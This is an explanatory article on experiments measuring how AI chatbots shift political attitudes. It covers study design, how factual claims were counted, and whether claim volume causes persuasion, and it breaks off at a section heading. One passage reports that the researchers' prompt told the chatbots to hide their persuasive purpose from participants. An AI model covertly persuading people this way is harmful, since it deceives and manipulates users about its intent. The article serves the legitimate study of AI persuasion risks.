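# Information density and claim volume in AI persuasion

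## How chatbot persuasion is measured, and the finding about claims

Chatbots can change people's political attitudes. After talking for ten minutes with a chatbot instructed to argue for a policy, people on average support that policy more than if they had talked with it about an unrelated subject, such as dogs. Since 2025, researchers have measured this shift in experiments with thousands of people and studied what makes it larger or smaller. The largest project, with tens of thousands of participants, came from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and several universities. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (*Science*, December 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that chatbots were most persuasive when they made many factual claims that a listener could check.

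### One participant, from first question to last

A British adult signs up through Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies. She writes a few sentences about the one thing she would change in the world, and a grading program turns away anyone whose answer is incoherent. She gives her age, education, party and other details, and then the software picks a political issue for her at random. Suppose it picks the proposal that the UK should cut its carbon emissions to zero by 2050, even if that makes food, fuel and housing more expensive.

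On a scale from 0 to 100, she rates how much she supports the proposal, how much she agrees that it would be a bad idea, and how much she agrees that it would have good consequences. Agreeing with the second item means opposing the proposal, so the researchers subtract that answer from 100 before averaging the three. For example, hypothetical answers of 40, 55 and 41 give (40 + 45 + 41) / 3 = 42. She also explains her view in a text box.

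The participant then chats with a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next and can reply fluently to almost anything. Before the conversation, the researchers give the model a prompt, a set of written instructions that the participant does not see. The instructions are to persuade her of a particular stance, or to strengthen her agreement if she already holds it. She has to stay for two turns and can continue for up to ten, but she is paid the same either way. The persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average, longer than participants had to stay to be paid.

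The prompt also instructs the model not to reveal that it is trying to persuade. Participants know from the consent form that they may talk with an AI, but they learn its purpose only in the debriefing at the end. Concealing the purpose probably makes the effects larger. A later experiment, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), reused the same persuasion prompt and 60 of the same stances to test the effect of disclosure, and participants changed their views less when they knew the chatbot's purpose.

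After the chat, she rates the same three statements again and explains any change in her own words. She also rates the conversation on how enjoyable it was, how much she learned, how strong the arguments were, and how understood she felt.

### Why her own before and after are not enough

Suppose her second score is 54. Some of the 12-point change might have happened without the chatbot. She has just spent several minutes writing out her reasons, which can change a person's mind by itself. People also rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, and some participants guess what the researchers are looking for and answer accordingly.

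A control group deals with this. Its members go through the same steps, with the same issue and the same three statements, but their chatbot talks with them about something non-political, such as cats, office work, printed books or iPhones. Whatever the procedure does to people's answers by itself, it does to the control group too. The persuasive effect is then the gap between the two groups' average scores after the conversation:

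$$\text{persuasive effect} = \bar{Y}_{\text{persuasion}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{control}}$$

If people who talked about Net Zero with a persuading chatbot average 60 afterwards and people who talked about cats average 51, the effect is 9 points. That does not mean that 9% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved by 9 points, or a few people by 50 and most by nothing. In the actual calculation the researchers fit a regression,

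$$Y_i = a + bT_i + cX_i + e_i$$

where $Y_i$ is a person's score after the conversation, $X_i$ is the score before it, and $T_i$ is 1 for people in the persuasion group and 0 for the control group. The persuasive effect is $b$. Including $X_i$ leaves the meaning of $b$ unchanged; it removes the large differences in where people started, so that the estimate is less noisy.

These comparisons depend on the software assigning participants to groups at random. With enough people, random assignment makes the groups similar on average in age, party, stubbornness and everything else, including traits nobody asked about. If participants chose their own group, those who picked a political chat might be more interested in politics or already undecided, and the difference between the groups would reflect that as much as the chatbot's effect.

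The same lottery also assigns each participant a model and a prompt for that model, and each combination of the two is called a condition. Because prompts are assigned at random, a difference in average effect between two prompts can be attributed to the prompts. The number of claims, however, depends on how the model responds to its prompt and to the conversation, so the claims finding is harder to interpret causally than a difference between prompts.

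Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only while people stay in the study. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a group but before giving a final rating. In the second of the three experiments, 1.5% of the control group dropped out, compared with 4.9% of those who talked with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore reran their analyses, counting every dropout as someone whose opinion had not changed, and the main results held.

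Later studies keep this basic design but change parts of it. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) used two American issues. Its control group watched an unrelated video or looked at a blank page, and on one issue another group watched a human advocate speak for 30 to 60 seconds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) added political behavior to the attitude ratings, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared chatbots with skilled human persuaders. Each effect is relative to the study's control group and issues, so a 9-point effect may not be the same amount of persuasion in two different studies.

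### The three experiments in *Science*

The project ran from December 2024 to May 2025. All participants were adults in the UK who spoke fluent English.

| Experiment | Dates | Participants | Models | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | December 4 to January 12 | 29,560 | 13 | Do larger models persuade more? |
| 2 | March 7 to April 10 | 27,605 | 5 | Can training make a model more persuasive? |
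| 3 | April 17 to May 9 | 19,812 | 4 | Newer commercial models, with and without added persuasion training |

The total of 76,977 participants that usually appears in summaries counts people once for each experiment they joined. Based on Prolific account numbers, 42,357 different people took part. They had more than 91,000 persuasive conversations, because participants in the first experiment could have two. The sample is not representative of the country, but weighting it to match the census on age, sex and education barely changed the results that the researchers checked.

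The 19 models argued for 707 stances. Ten came from polls by the company YouGov. For the other 697, the researchers combined further YouGov topics with stances that OpenAI's GPT-4o generated across 15 policy areas, then filtered the list by hand. They describe the set as politically balanced, but they classified 49.4% of the stances in the larger list as Labour-side, 31.1% as Conservative-side and the rest as neither, so that list leans somewhat toward Labour.

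Four things varied.

**Model size.** The researchers measured size by the amount of computation used in the first stage of training, when a model learns from raw text. This amount varies by more than four orders of magnitude, from a tiny model that runs on a laptop to xAI's Grok-3. Where companies do not publish the figure, the researchers used outside estimates.

Post-training is the further training developers give a model after it has learned from raw text, and it shapes how the model converses. Companies do it in their own undisclosed ways, which makes it hard to compare their models by size alone. To solve this for the open models, which anyone can download and modify, the researchers trained all of them on the same 100,000 ordinary conversations.

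They then tried two methods aimed at persuasion. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from experiment 1. The second uses a reward model, a separate model trained on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply will change a participant's attitude most. At every turn the chatbot drafts 12 replies (20 in experiment 3), the reward model scores them, and the participant sees only the one with the highest score. Reward models usually guide further training, but this one only chooses among the chatbot's drafts and doesn't change the chatbot itself.

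**The prompt.** Every persuading chatbot received the basic instruction to argue for its stance. On top of that, the software drew one of eight strategies, most of them from research on how people persuade each other:

- *information*: lead with data, studies and expert opinion, and prefer facts the user is unlikely to know
- *deep canvassing*: ask open questions and listen first, argue later
- *storytelling*: describe what happened to particular people
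- *moral reframing*: find out what the user values and connect the stance to it
- *norms*: point to others in the community who already agree
- *debate*: behave like a professional advocate and rebut every objection
- *mega*: all of the above, to mix as the model sees fit
- *none*: be as persuasive as you can

**Personalization.** About half of the persuading chatbots knew something about the participant before the conversation began. The rest did not.

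The average persuasive effect across all conditions was 9.4 points. It was 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the stance, which makes sense because someone who already rates a policy at 95 has little room to move up. Reading a single 200-word message by GPT-4o shifted attitudes by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model shifted them by about 3 points more. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained a month later, so the ratings reflect more than passing politeness toward the chatbot.

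### The finding, and what people had expected instead

The models were most persuasive when they filled their messages with fact-checkable claims. Prompts and training methods that increased the number of these claims also tended to increase the persuasive effect. The most persuasive prompt was the information prompt, which was 27% more persuasive than the bare instruction to be persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract the claims from every message, and they estimate that the number of claims explains 44% of the variability in persuasive effect across all their conditions.

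The researchers define information density as the total number of fact-checkable claims the AI makes in one conversation, although the name suggests a rate, such as claims per hundred words. A long conversation with 20 claims therefore counts as denser than a short one with 10, even if the short one has more claims per word.

One concern before these experiments was that larger models might be more persuasive. Language models had become better at many tasks as developers put more computation into them. If persuasion improved in the same way, the few companies and governments able to afford the largest models would also own the most persuasive ones. *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs*, the University of Oxford's announcement of the paper, calls this "a common fear" and reports that size played a modest role.

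"Modest" describes the gain expected from the next step up from today's largest systems. The gap between small and large models was considerable in experiment 1, where the smallest model, with half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), moved people by about 1.2 points and Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, moved them by 8.7. Across all the models, ten times more computation went with 1.59 additional points, and the trend line predicts 3.19 for a hundredfold increase. By comparison, the August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed by 3.5 points even though they are thought to be the same size. As far as outsiders can tell, the change OpenAI made between them was in post-training. Among the commercial models alone, the relation between size and persuasion was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, as one would expect if each company's training method outweighs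 the effect of size.

The other concern was personal targeting. In 2016 Cambridge Analytica became famous for claiming it could sway voters with messages fitted to their individual profiles. A chatbot looks ideal for this because it can write a new message for every person. Some researchers found that targeting had large effects, while others found small effects or none.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested three ways of personalizing the chatbot's messages. In experiment 1, they put the participant's starting score and written explanation into the prompt. In experiment 2, they trained some models on conversations accompanied by a fuller profile, which covered age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence, and how much the issue mattered to the participant. In experiments 2 and 3, the reward model received that profile as input when selecting among replies.

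Together, these methods added 0.43 points (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points without personalization, or about 5% more. No single method added a full point in any experiment. The samples were large enough to distinguish the gain from zero, and half a point over millions of voters could matter in a close election. But changing the prompt or post-training could add much more.

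The 0.43 points measure only what a profile of the participant adds. A chatbot without a profile still reads everything the participant types and can answer her objections as she raises them. Every chatbot in the experiments could tailor its replies this way, so the result doesn't show how much this kind of tailoring contributes.

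## What counts as a claim, and how claims are counted

A fact-checkable claim is a statement that someone could compare with evidence and find accurate or inaccurate. "London has more people than Manchester" counts as one claim. "Manchester has more people than London" also counts as one, even though it is false. "London is a nicer place to live than Manchester" doesn't count, because no evidence could show whether it is true.

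Persuasive messages are usually harder to sort. Here is an invented one, about two invented towns:

> Northby should make its buses free. Many families there spend a large share of their income on getting to work. When Eastby scrapped fares in 2019, ridership rose by 30% and car traffic fell. Fares cover only a fifth of what Northby's buses cost to run, so the council would lose less than people think. Northby's first bus ran in 1911. Free buses will bring shoppers back to the high street. A town that cares about its poorest residents should want that. Remember, Eastby's buses carried almost a third more people.

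The opening sentence is an opinion, the position the writer wants people to accept. The sentence about caring for the poorest residents is also an opinion. The sentence about shoppers is a prediction that nobody can check today, although someone could in five years. If the writer had said "the council expects free buses to bring shoppers back", the sentence would contain a claim about a forecast, because a fact-checker could look up whether the council expects that.

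An argument gives reasons for a conclusion. In the sentence about fares, the reason is that fares cover only a fifth of the costs, and the conclusion is that scrapping them would lose the council less than people think. An argument can contain many claims or none. For example, "You would want help if you were poor, so you should help others" contains no claims, because there is nothing in it to look up.

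A claim is also evidence if it supports the position being argued. The Eastby figures are evidence for free buses. The date of Northby's first bus is just as checkable, but it gives no reason to support the policy.

### Counting one paragraph by two rules

A strict counter might count at most one claim per sentence, and only if it is specific enough to look up, concerns the past or present, is relevant to the proposal and has not appeared before. A lenient counter might count every separate assertion about the past, present or future.

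| Sentence | Strict | Lenient | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northby should make its buses free | 0 | 0 | opinion |
| Many families spend a large share of their income on travel | 0 | 1 | vague statistic |
| Eastby scrapped fares in 2019, ridership rose by 30%, traffic fell | 1 | 3 | compound sentence |
| Fares cover a fifth of costs, so the council would lose less than people think | 1 | 2 | claim plus conclusion |
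| Northby's first bus ran in 1911 | 0 | 1 | irrelevant fact |
| Free buses will bring shoppers back | 0 | 1 | prediction |
| A caring town should want that | 0 | 0 | opinion |
| Eastby's buses carried almost a third more people | 0 | 1 | repetition |
| **Total** | **2** | **9** | |

The same 91 words contain two claims or nine. Neither counter has made a mistake.

The compound sentence causes the largest disagreement. It could count as one claim about what happened in Eastby, or as three that a fact-checker would have to look up separately. Splitting it makes sense for rating accuracy, since the ridership figure might be right and the traffic statement wrong. Splitting also makes the count depend partly on how finely the counter divides sentences.

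The vague statistic is difficult because a fact-checker could find surveys of family transport spending and still not know whether "many" and "a large share" are accurate. If the writer replaced "many families" with "38% of families" and "a large share" with "a tenth", the message would not get longer, but the strict count would rise by one. A strict count therefore rises when persuaders are more precise, even if they make no more points.

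Whether to count repetition depends on the purpose. "Almost a third" restates the 30% figure, so someone measuring how much new material a listener received should leave it out, while someone studying the effect of repetition would want to count it. Whether to count the fact about 1911 also depends on the purpose, because it could make the writer seem more knowledgeable without supporting the policy.

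### Per conversation, per message and per hundred words

Once a counter has settled on a rule, there are still several ways to report the result. Two made-up chatbots show how much the choice of unit can matter:

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 4 | 10 |
| Words per message | 50 | 150 |
| Claims per conversation | 8 | 12 |
| Claims per message | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Claims per 100 words | 4.0 | 0.8 |

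Hackenburg and colleagues use "information density" to mean the total number of claims per conversation. By that measure, Chatbot B has the higher density, even though Chatbot A makes five times as many claims per hundred words.

The total number of claims is a sensible measure for a study of persuasion because it shows how much checkable material reached the participant. But it depends on the participant as well as the chatbot, because someone who keeps chatting receives more messages and therefore more claims.

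In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Adrian Rauchfleisch and Andreas Jungherr gave all participants the same chatbot but warned some of them beforehand that it would try to persuade them. The chatbot made almost the same number of claims per message to warned and unwarned participants (2.04 and 2.00). However, warned participants chatted for slightly longer, and the chatbot made about 8.9 claims per conversation to them and 8.0 to the others, a gap of 12%. The server that ran the chatbot had no information about who had seen the warning, so the chatbot could not have adjusted its behavior to it directly.

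### How GPT-4o counted 466,769 claims

Hackenburg and colleagues gave GPT-4o the chatbots' messages one at a time and instructed it to extract every fact-checkable claim. For each message, it returned a numbered list of claims, or an empty list if it found none. A conversation's claim count is the total number of claims listed for its messages.

GPT-4o extracted 466,769 claims from 668,823 messages, an average of 0.70 per message, or a little over five per conversation. Because the average is below one, many messages must have contained no claims. This is expected, since some of the chatbots were instructed to begin by asking questions and listening.

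The instructions answer some of the questions that the bus example raises. GPT-4o had to write each claim so that a fact-checker could understand it without the rest of the message. For example, "The proposal would cost £2 billion" would have to name the proposal and the country. GPT-4o also had to keep dates, sources and qualifications with the claims they belonged to. In the Eastby sentence, this suggests treating "when Eastby scrapped fares in 2019" as context for the other two statements, which would give two claims instead of the lenient counter's three.

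GPT-4o was also told to leave out anything "very obvious or extremely common knowledge". Researchers who automate fact-checking usually separate whether a statement can be checked from whether it is worth checking, which they call check-worthiness. "Britain has a prime minister", for example, can be checked but isn't worth checking. Hackenburg and colleagues combined the two judgments in a single instruction, so a change in the count could come from either one. Common knowledge also varies between people, so a British nurse and an American student would probably disagree about which facts on NHS waiting times are obvious.

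The instructions contain no rule for predictions, vague statistics or repetition within a message, so GPT-4o had to decide how to handle them. It also processed each message separately, so it would presumably have extracted a statistic twice if it appeared in both the first and fifth messages.

The instructions don't mention relevance either. In discussing their results, Hackenburg and colleagues describe the claims as "potentially relevant to their argument", but GPT-4o had to extract all the claims in a message, including facts like the one about 1911. Overall, the procedure is closer to the lenient rule than to the strict one.

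### How closely the counts match those of people

To test the procedure, Hackenburg and colleagues hired two professional fact-checkers through the KSJ fact-checking project and the freelance marketplace Upwork to each count the claims in the same 198 messages. The average of their two counts for each message had a correlation of 0.87 with GPT-4o's count (95% confidence interval 0.84 to 0.90).

This is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell a message with many claims from a message with few. It is weaker evidence that GPT-4o's counts are accurate, because a correlation can be high even when one set of counts is consistently larger than the other. If the fact-checkers counted 1, 2, 3 and 4 claims in four messages and GPT-4o counted 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation would be exactly 1. Doubling every count would not affect which prompts appear to produce more claims, but it would halve the estimated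 persuasive effect of each additional claim.

The choice of messages also affects the correlation. The researchers selected messages with claim counts spread evenly from 0 to 10, whereas the average message in the experiments had 0.70 claims. The even spread was useful because a random sample would have contained very few messages with many claims. But it also makes a high correlation easier to reach, since it is easier to tell nine claims from one than two from one.

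A rough calculation gives an idea of the size of this effect. Counts spread evenly over the whole numbers from 0 to 10 have a standard deviation (a measure of typical distance from the average) of about 3.2. Assume that the human counts equal GPT-4o's plus random error. A correlation of 0.87 then implies an error with a standard deviation of about 1.8 claims per message:

$$r = \sqrt{\frac{10}{10 + 1.8^2}} \approx 0.87$$

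Here 10 is the variance of the counts, the square of their standard deviation. If the counts in everyday messages had a standard deviation of only 1.5 and the error stayed the same size, the correlation would fall to about 0.64. The true figure is probably higher, because people and GPT-4o have less to disagree about in a message with few claims. Still, the 0.87 was measured on a deliberately varied sample, and agreement on ordinary messages may be lower.

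Random errors of this kind have little effect on the main finding, because the researchers compare averages over hundreds or thousands of conversations, and overcounts and undercounts mostly cancel. Errors that depend on writing style would not cancel. For example, if GPT-4o detects claims more easily when a chatbot lists them with percentages than when it works them into a story, the information prompt would appear to add more claims than it really did.

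The 198 messages can't rule this out, because they all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, in the second conversation of experiment 1. So GPT-4o was counting claims in text GPT-4o had written. The fact-checkers did not see messages from Grok-3, which made about three times as many claims per conversation under the information prompt, or from the smallest open models, whose writing is presumably less clear.

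Because writing style might mislead both GPT-4o and the fact-checkers, Hackenburg and colleagues repeated their analyses with a measure that involves no counting. After the conversation, participants had rated their agreement with the statement "I feel like I learned a lot" from 0 to 100. Using these ratings instead of the claim counts led to the same conclusions.

Asking participants how much they learned helps, although a person who has just changed her mind may report having learned a lot because of that. Learning ratings and claim counts also don't always rank models in the same order. Under the information prompt in experiment 3, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made 22, but participants' average learning rating was 75 for Grok-3 and 79 for GPT-4.5.

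More reassuring is how little the counts changed when the researchers ran the same models again. Experiments 2 and 3 both included GPT-4.5 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, with new conversations about the same set of issues:

| Model and prompt | Claims per conversation, experiment 2 | Claims per conversation, experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024), information prompt | 11.6 | 10.9 |
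| GPT-4o (August 2024), other prompts | 2.8 | 2.9 |
| GPT-4.5, information prompt | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.5, other prompts | 8.0 | 8.3 |

The differences are all between 4% and 7%. GPT-4o seems to apply its counting rule consistently, at least to text by the same model on the same subjects, though the rule may be debatable.

### Why 0.70 and 2.01 are hard to compare

In August 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr published counts made with the same extraction instructions, again using GPT-4o as the counter. Their persuading chatbot ran on a newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.6-terra, and received the 2025 information prompt word for word. GPT-4o found 12,681 claims in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message, about 2.9 times the 2025 figure of 0.70.

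Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that the newer model is the most obvious explanation for the difference, but they note that they can't be certain because they did not run a controlled comparison. The 2025 data suggest the prompt as a simpler explanation.

All of the 2026 conversations used the information prompt. In 2025 the software chose among eight prompts, so only about one conversation in eight used it. The figure of 0.70 also averages over all 19 models, including one with half a billion parameters. It therefore describes the typical message across a very mixed set of prompts and models, not what a good commercial model does when told to present facts.

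Experiment 3 allows a closer comparison because Hackenburg and colleagues report its claim counts separately for the information prompt. Their counts are per conversation, so the last column below divides them by seven, the average number of turns in the 2025 conversations, to give a rough figure per message. The per-message figure for GPT-5.6-terra was measured directly.

| Model | Other prompts, per conversation | Information prompt, per conversation | Information prompt, per message |
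|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2.9 | 10.9 | about 1.6 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 9.4 | 27.8 | about 4.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | 8.3 | 22.3 | about 3.2 |
| Grok-3 | 13.0 | 35.3 | about 5.0 |
| GPT-5.6-terra (2026) | not tested | 8.5 | 2.0 |

Switching to the information prompt multiplied each 2025 model's claim count by 2.7 to 3.7. This increase is about as large as the gap between the two studies, even though the model stayed the same.

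With the prompt held constant, the newer model no longer looks unusually dense. It made fewer claims per conversation than any of the four older models in the table and, if dividing by seven is roughly right, fewer per message than three of them. Conversations under the information prompt may have been longer or shorter than average. But even if every conversation with the March 2025 version of GPT-4o had run to the ten-turn limit, its 27.8 claims per conversation would come to about 2.8 per message, still more than the newer model's 2.01.

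This does not show that newer models make fewer claims, because the studies differ in several other ways that could raise or lower the count.

The 2026 conversations lasted at most six turns, and the chatbot sent 4.2 messages on average. Their short length lowers the number of claims per conversation but might raise the number per message, because the information prompt instructs the chatbot to lead with its most compelling evidence, and that opening makes up most of a short conversation.

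Rauchfleisch and Jungherr chose 60 of the 2025 stances, mostly ones on which the earlier chatbots had been especially persuasive. The total number of claims GPT-4o extracted per issue ranged from 69 to 487, with a median of 208. Random assignment put about 25 conversations on each issue, so uneven group sizes are unlikely to explain this sevenfold range. Some issues probably have more statistics for a chatbot to cite. Two studies that use the same model and prompt can therefore get different claim counts if they choose different issues.

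The 2025 paper does not give its temperature setting, so Rauchfleisch and Jungherr ran the claim extraction at temperature 0. This makes a model choose its most probable next word, which reduces variation between runs. The 2025 paper's methods section also identifies the model that counted claims only as GPT-4o, a name that covers several versions. The August 2024 and March 2025 versions wrote very differently when used to persuade, and they might not count claims identically.

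Comparisons within one study avoid most of these problems because the same counter applies the same rule to every conversation, and random assignment spreads the issues evenly across prompts. A finding that one prompt produced three times as many claims as another is therefore fairly reliable, unless writing style affects the count.

The best way to compare claim counts between studies would be to run a single extractor over both sets of transcripts and compare only conversations with the same prompt, similar lengths and the same issues. Without that, readers should check the prompt and the unit behind each count before drawing conclusions about the models.

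## Whether the number of claims causes the persuasion

The information prompt makes a chatbot more persuasive and makes it state more facts. There is little doubt about either effect, because the software assigns the prompts at random. It is harder to show that the extra facts cause the extra persuasion. The prompt may also change the chatbot's messages in other ways that persuade people, just as a personal trainer who has clients lift weights may help them lose weight mainly through advice about food.

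### The argument from prompts to claims

To conclude from the experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues that claims change minds, one needs three premises:

- The software assigns prompts at random, so the people who get each prompt are alike on average.
- The prompts change how many claims the chatbot makes.
- The prompts change attitudes only by changing the number of claims.

If all three hold, a simple division gives the effect of one claim:

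$$\beta = \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{information}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{basic}}}{\bar{C}_{\text{information}} - \bar{C}_{\text{basic}}}$$

Here $\bar{Y}$ is the average attitude after the conversation and $\bar{C}$ is the average claim count. If the information prompt added 8 claims and 2.4 points, the estimated effect would be 0.3 points per claim. Statisticians call this an instrumental-variable estimate because it uses the prompt as an instrument, meaning an outside influence on the claim count.

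Random assignment takes care of the similarity between groups, and the claim counts confirm that the prompts change them. The word "only" is an assumption. A prompt is a paragraph of instructions, and the chatbot follows all of it. Suppose the information prompt also makes the messages longer by $\Delta W$ words, each of which moves attitudes by a small amount $\gamma$. With $\Delta C$ as the number of added claims, the division then gives

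$$\beta + \gamma \frac{\Delta W}{\Delta C}$$

If the messages' extra length produced half of the 2.4 points in the example, each claim adds only 0.15 points, but the division still gives 0.3. A larger sample would not correct this error, only narrow the margin of error around 0.3.

The estimate that claims explain 44% of the variability in persuasion depends on the same assumption. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a random forest, a prediction method that averages many decision trees, to predict the claim count in each randomized condition. They then used those predicted counts to predict attitudes, and compared the result with a baseline that ignores claims and a ceiling that uses everything about the condition. So the 44% is a share of the differences between conditions, which are much smaller than the differences between people. It also includes the effects of anything else that varies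 with the number of claims across conditions.

The study's data give reason to doubt that claims are the only route to persuasion. When a reward model chose among their drafts, the open models made 1.15 more claims per conversation and became 2.32 points more persuasive. Across prompts, each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.30 points, so 1.15 more claims should have added only about 0.35. The commercial models in experiment 3 show a similar mismatch, with 0.32 more claims and a gain of 0.80 points. Each claim may persuade more when a small model makes few of them, or the reward model may have picked better claims. But a chatbot can evidently become much more persuasive while making few additional claims. In their discussion, the researchers call claims "a key mechanism driving these persuasion gains", which is somewhat stronger than the design supports.

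### What else an information prompt changes

A chatbot that follows the information prompt and leads with facts will probably also write longer messages, use more precise figures, name more sources, adopt a different tone and come across as an expert. Any of these could persuade people by itself, and length is the most serious alternative explanation.

Replacing a vague quantity with an exact figure can raise the claim count, so the effect of precision is hard to separate from the effect of the count, even in principle. If precise statements persuade better than vague ones, the count and persuasion will rise together even when the chatbot makes no additional points.

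Citations may also account for some of the persuasion. A reader may trust a figure more because it is attributed to a university, even without checking the source. Counting claims doesn't capture this effect, because a claim counts the same with or without a source. Hackenburg and colleagues did not vary citations separately, so their results can't show how much citations contribute.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* counted words that signal conviction, such as intensifiers, and words that signal doubt. The AI used fewer intensifiers and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not shrink its advantage. This makes confident wording a less likely explanation, although the study compared AI with people and didn't directly test what one prompt does to a chatbot's tone.

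One possible source of apparent expertise is the listener's idea of the speaker, such as a belief that computers know everything. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people that tested whether it matters that the messenger is an AI. The conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs even when participants thought the chatbot was human.

The number of facts may also persuade by making the speaker seem knowledgeable. A listener who hears one statistic after another may give way without weighing any of them. In that case the number of claims does cause persuasion, and the "only" premise still holds, though the claims work as a signal of knowledge and not as reasons. *AI out-persuades expert humans* mentions this possibility along with two others. Each claim might add a little persuasion, or a larger number might raise the chance that one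 of them suits the listener. The paper says its data can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Why averages can line up when individuals don't

Across the eight prompts, the correlation between average claim count and average persuasion was 0.76, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The pattern is even tighter in the 2026 comparison of AI and human persuaders, where claim counts account for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect across 13 condition averages. These strong relationships between averages don't mean that the claims nearly decide whether someone changes her mind, and a made-up example shows why.

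Take a set of prompts whose claim counts have a standard deviation of 3, and assume that every claim really adds 0.3 points. The claims then make the prompts' effects differ by a standard deviation of 0.9 points. People's attitudes also move for all sorts of reasons of their own, say with a standard deviation of 15 points. Among individuals, the correlation between claims heard and attitude change is

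$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 15^2}} \approx 0.06$$

Now average over 1,000 people per prompt. The individual variation shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, to about 0.474 points, and the correlation between the averages becomes

$$\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{0.9^2 + 0.474^2}} \approx 0.88$$

Averaging has only removed noise, and each claim persuades exactly as much as before. A campaign that talks to a million people cares about the averages, so the higher correlation isn't misleading in itself. But the correlation describes prompts, and it would be wrong to use it to predict how a particular conversation will go.

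Hackenburg and colleagues also corrected their correlation of 0.76 for the remaining noise in the averages. If the number of claims were the only relevant difference between the prompts, the corrected correlation should be close to 1. The square of 0.76 is 0.58, so the number of claims is associated with a little over half of the variation in persuasion between prompts. The interval is very wide because there were only eight prompts, and it rules out almost nothing except a negative correlation.

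With so few prompts, other properties of the prompts can correlate with persuasion as well as the number of claims does. For example, the deep canvassing prompt persuaded less than the bare instruction to be persuasive. This may be because the chatbot gave few facts, or because it spent half the conversation asking questions instead of arguing.

Comparing individuals within one prompt doesn't solve the problem, because participants influence how many claims they hear. A skeptic who keeps asking for evidence will hear many claims but may hardly change their view, which makes claims look less persuasive than they are. Someone who enjoys the conversation will stay longer, hear many claims and perhaps change their view a lot, which can make claims look more persuasive than they are. The data don't show how large each effect is.

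### Experiments that take the facts away

A more direct test is to tell a chatbot to persuade without facts. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test, run during the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Each participant talked with a chatbot that argued for one of two leading candidates, Mark Carney or Pierre Poilievre in Canada and Rafał Trzaskowski or Karol Nawrocki in Poland. Before and after the conversation, participants rated their preference between the two on a scale from 0 to 100.

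The effect here is the difference between people who heard opposite sides. There is no neutral control group, so this difference combines two shifts in opposite directions and is about twice the effect of one chatbot.

| | Canada | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,530 | 2,118 |
| Gap with the ordinary prompt | 10.0 points | 9.9 points |
| Reduction when told to avoid facts (95% interval) | 5.9 (2.5 to 9.3) | 7.7 (3.7 to 11.8) |
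| Gap that remains | 4.2 points | 2.2 points |

The instruction reduced the persuasive effect by 59% in Canada and 78% in Poland. In Poland, Lin and colleagues also tested a chatbot that did not personalize its messages and one with a less specific prompt. These changes reduced the effect by 1.6 and 1.8 points, but neither reduction was statistically distinguishable from zero. So the loss was not simply the result of changing the prompt.

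The chatbot for Nawrocki did especially badly without facts, moving people toward him by only 0.4 points on average. His supporters ended up 3.3 points closer to his opponent. Supporters near the end of the scale have room to move mostly toward his opponent, so part of that shift might have happened anyway.

The instruction, though, told the chatbot to avoid evidence and reason-based strategies as well as facts. Lin and colleagues had two language models rate how much each conversation used 27 persuasion strategies. By these ratings, the chatbots without facts also did less to make participants think critically about the issue and rebutted fewer objections in advance. A chatbot that isn't allowed to give reasons can do little except be friendly, tell stories and appeal to hope. Some of the drop in persuasion could therefore come from losing arguments, which don't have to contain checkable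 claims.

The removal of facts was also incomplete. Lin and colleagues rated the accuracy of the chatbots' statements, and their Canadian analysis includes 4,475 ratings, 2,978 of them from the ordinary version. That leaves about 1,500 from the version meant to exclude facts, which had almost the same number of participants. Because that version still made checkable statements, removing every fact might reduce persuasion even more than the table shows.

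Costello, Pennycook and Rand used a similar design on conspiracy theories. In *Just the facts*, they divided 1,297 people among eight versions of a conversation in which GPT-4 tried to weaken their belief in a conspiracy theory. They told some participants that the AI wanted to change their minds, asked others to debate it, and had it give others concise replies. Belief fell in these versions, and also when the AI supplied information without otherwise trying to persuade. Only the version in which the AI tried to persuade without presenting any counterevidence failed to reduce belief.

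Giving people facts worked even without trying to persuade them, but trying to persuade them without facts did not. This result is more balanced than the one from the elections because facts and persuasion were each removed in turn. It is also evidence against tone as an explanation, since a chatbot that only informs presumably sounds different from one that tries to persuade.

There are two reasons for caution. If the groups were equal, each of the eight versions had about 160 people, few enough that the study could miss a small effect. Also, evidence can directly contradict a conspiracy theory, which is a belief about what happened, but support for Net Zero depends partly on a person's values, so facts may change it less.

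Both studies give good evidence that facts matter, but much weaker evidence that the number of facts does. Going from almost no facts to several changes the kind of conversation a chatbot is having, while going from 10 to 25 only adds more facts, so the effect of the first change is weak evidence about the effect of the second.

### Conversation against a written message

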